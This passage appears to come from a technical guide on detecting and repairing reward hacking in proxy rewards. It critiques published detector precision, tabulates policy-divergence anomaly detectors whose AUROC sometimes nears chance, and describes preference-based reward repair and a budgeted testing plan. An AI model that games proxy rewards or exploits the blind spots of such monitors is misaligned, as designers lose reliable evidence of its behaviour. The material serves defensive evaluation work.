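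Published detection rates are less informative about such tests than they appear. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) report that, across 15 environments, 78.4% of the episodes they flagged contained hacking (precision) and they flagged 81.7% of the episodes that did (recall). The paper is now titled *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, but the 2025 version obtained these figures with six detectors that monitor training for signs such as sudden jumps in reward, unusual sequences of actions, or a falling correlation between proxy and true reward. None of the detectors edits an output and scores it again, and two require the true reward, which a designer may not have.

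The figures come from 2,156 episodes labelled by experts. Shihab and colleagues describe these once as the full labelled set and once as episodes without hacking, which cannot both be right. They also used the set to choose the detection thresholds, though with cross-validation. Precision would fall where hacking is rarer. If 20% of the labelled episodes contained hacking, the detectors must have flagged about 5.6% of those without hacking. In a project where only 2% of episodes contain hacking, the same error rates would give a precision of 23%, so more than three in four alarms would be false.

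Stress tests can only find weaknesses that someone thought to test. Reading the responses that best-of-N selects at large N is a good way to find more weaknesses to test. If those responses are all unusually long or full of citations, the designer can lengthen ordinary responses or add citations to them and check whether the proxy reward rises.

### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

A designer who can't measure the true objective often enough can check whether a trained policy behaves very differently from a trusted one. Pan and colleagues tested this on traffic and COVID policies of different sizes. One of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic based on its true reward and left out the ambiguous ones. For each task, the trusted policy was a small or medium-sized one with acceptable results.

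Each detector runs the unknown policy and, at regular steps, compares its action probabilities with those of the trusted policy in the same state. It measures the difference with either the Jensen–Shannon or the Hellinger distance, then takes the mean or range of these distances over the run as the anomaly score. The table gives the *AUROC*, the probability that a random problematic policy gets a higher anomaly score than a random acceptable one, which would be 50% for guessing.

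| Task and fault in the proxy | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, misweighting | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, scope | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, ontological | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, misweighting | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
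| COVID, ontological | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector fell below 60% on at least one task. The samples are also very small. In the first task, seven problematic and three acceptable policies form only 21 pairs, and 81.0% means 17 of them were in the right order. Random scores would do at least this well 9% of the time. The best COVID result is stronger, with a one-sided p-value of 0.011, but it is one of 15 results in the table.

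These detectors measure how much a policy's behaviour differs from the trusted policy's, rather than whether it is harmful, so a much better policy may also trigger an alarm. An alarm is therefore a reason for a person to watch some runs. The absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that a policy is harmless, because AUROC can be close to 50%.

### Repairing a rejected proxy

A proxy that fails one of these tests may need only a small correction. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method that first trains a policy on the flawed proxy. People then compare this policy's runs with those of a reference policy, and a neural network learns a correction to add to the proxy. The method keeps the correction close to zero where the proxy agrees with people's preferences. Where they disagree, it favours lowering the worse run's reward over raising the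 better run's. The training and correction steps are then repeated.

In the traffic example, people would prefer runs where cars merge over runs where they wait on the ramp, and the correction would lower the reward for keeping cars on the ramp. On Pan and colleagues' reward-hacking benchmarks, the method needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. Those preferences came from simulated people, and real people's preferences would be less consistent. The corrected reward is a new candidate, so the designer has to test it on fresh items.

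### Choosing tests on a small budget

The table compares the main methods.

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | What limits the sample | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | A trusted ranking of existing behaviour | Expert time | Independent items ranked | An exploit that none of the items contains |
| Reward distance | The true reward as a function | Computing rewards for many transitions | Transitions available, and how varied they are | An exploit in states that the data seldom cover |
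| Trial optimisation | A policy to optimise and true scores for the results | Sampling or training, then evaluation | Prompts for best-of-N, independent runs for training | Hacking that begins only with a stronger policy or longer training |
| Stress tests | Edits with a known effect on quality | Writing and checking the edits | Independent outputs edited | A weakness that nobody thought to test |

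Suppose a designer has 20 candidate rewards for a language model and an expert who can make about 300 judgements. The designer can measure distances between the candidates without the expert, and so can start by removing duplicates. The expert then ranks 12 responses to one prompt, which takes at most 66 comparisons, and the designer discards the candidates that clearly disagree with the ranking. Next, the designer stress-tests the remaining candidates on 20 edited answers. The expert checks each edit only once, because the designer can reuse the same edits for every candidate.

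If three candidates remain, the next step is to test each with best-of-N. For each candidate and each of 30 prompts, the expert compares the response picked at N = 4 with the one picked at N = 256, without knowing which is which, for a total of 90 comparisons. If heavier selection made no difference, the expert would prefer the N = 4 response on 20 or more of the 30 prompts only about 5% of the time, so that result is a good reason to drop the candidate.

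About 120 judgements are then left for training. The designer should give the best remaining candidate a short trial run and use perhaps half of the judgements to compare its checkpoints with the original policy. The other half should go to the full training run, because hacking may begin only then. If training is very fast, as in a gridworld where a run takes minutes and the true score is computed automatically, the designer can train on every distinct candidate and skip the ranking.
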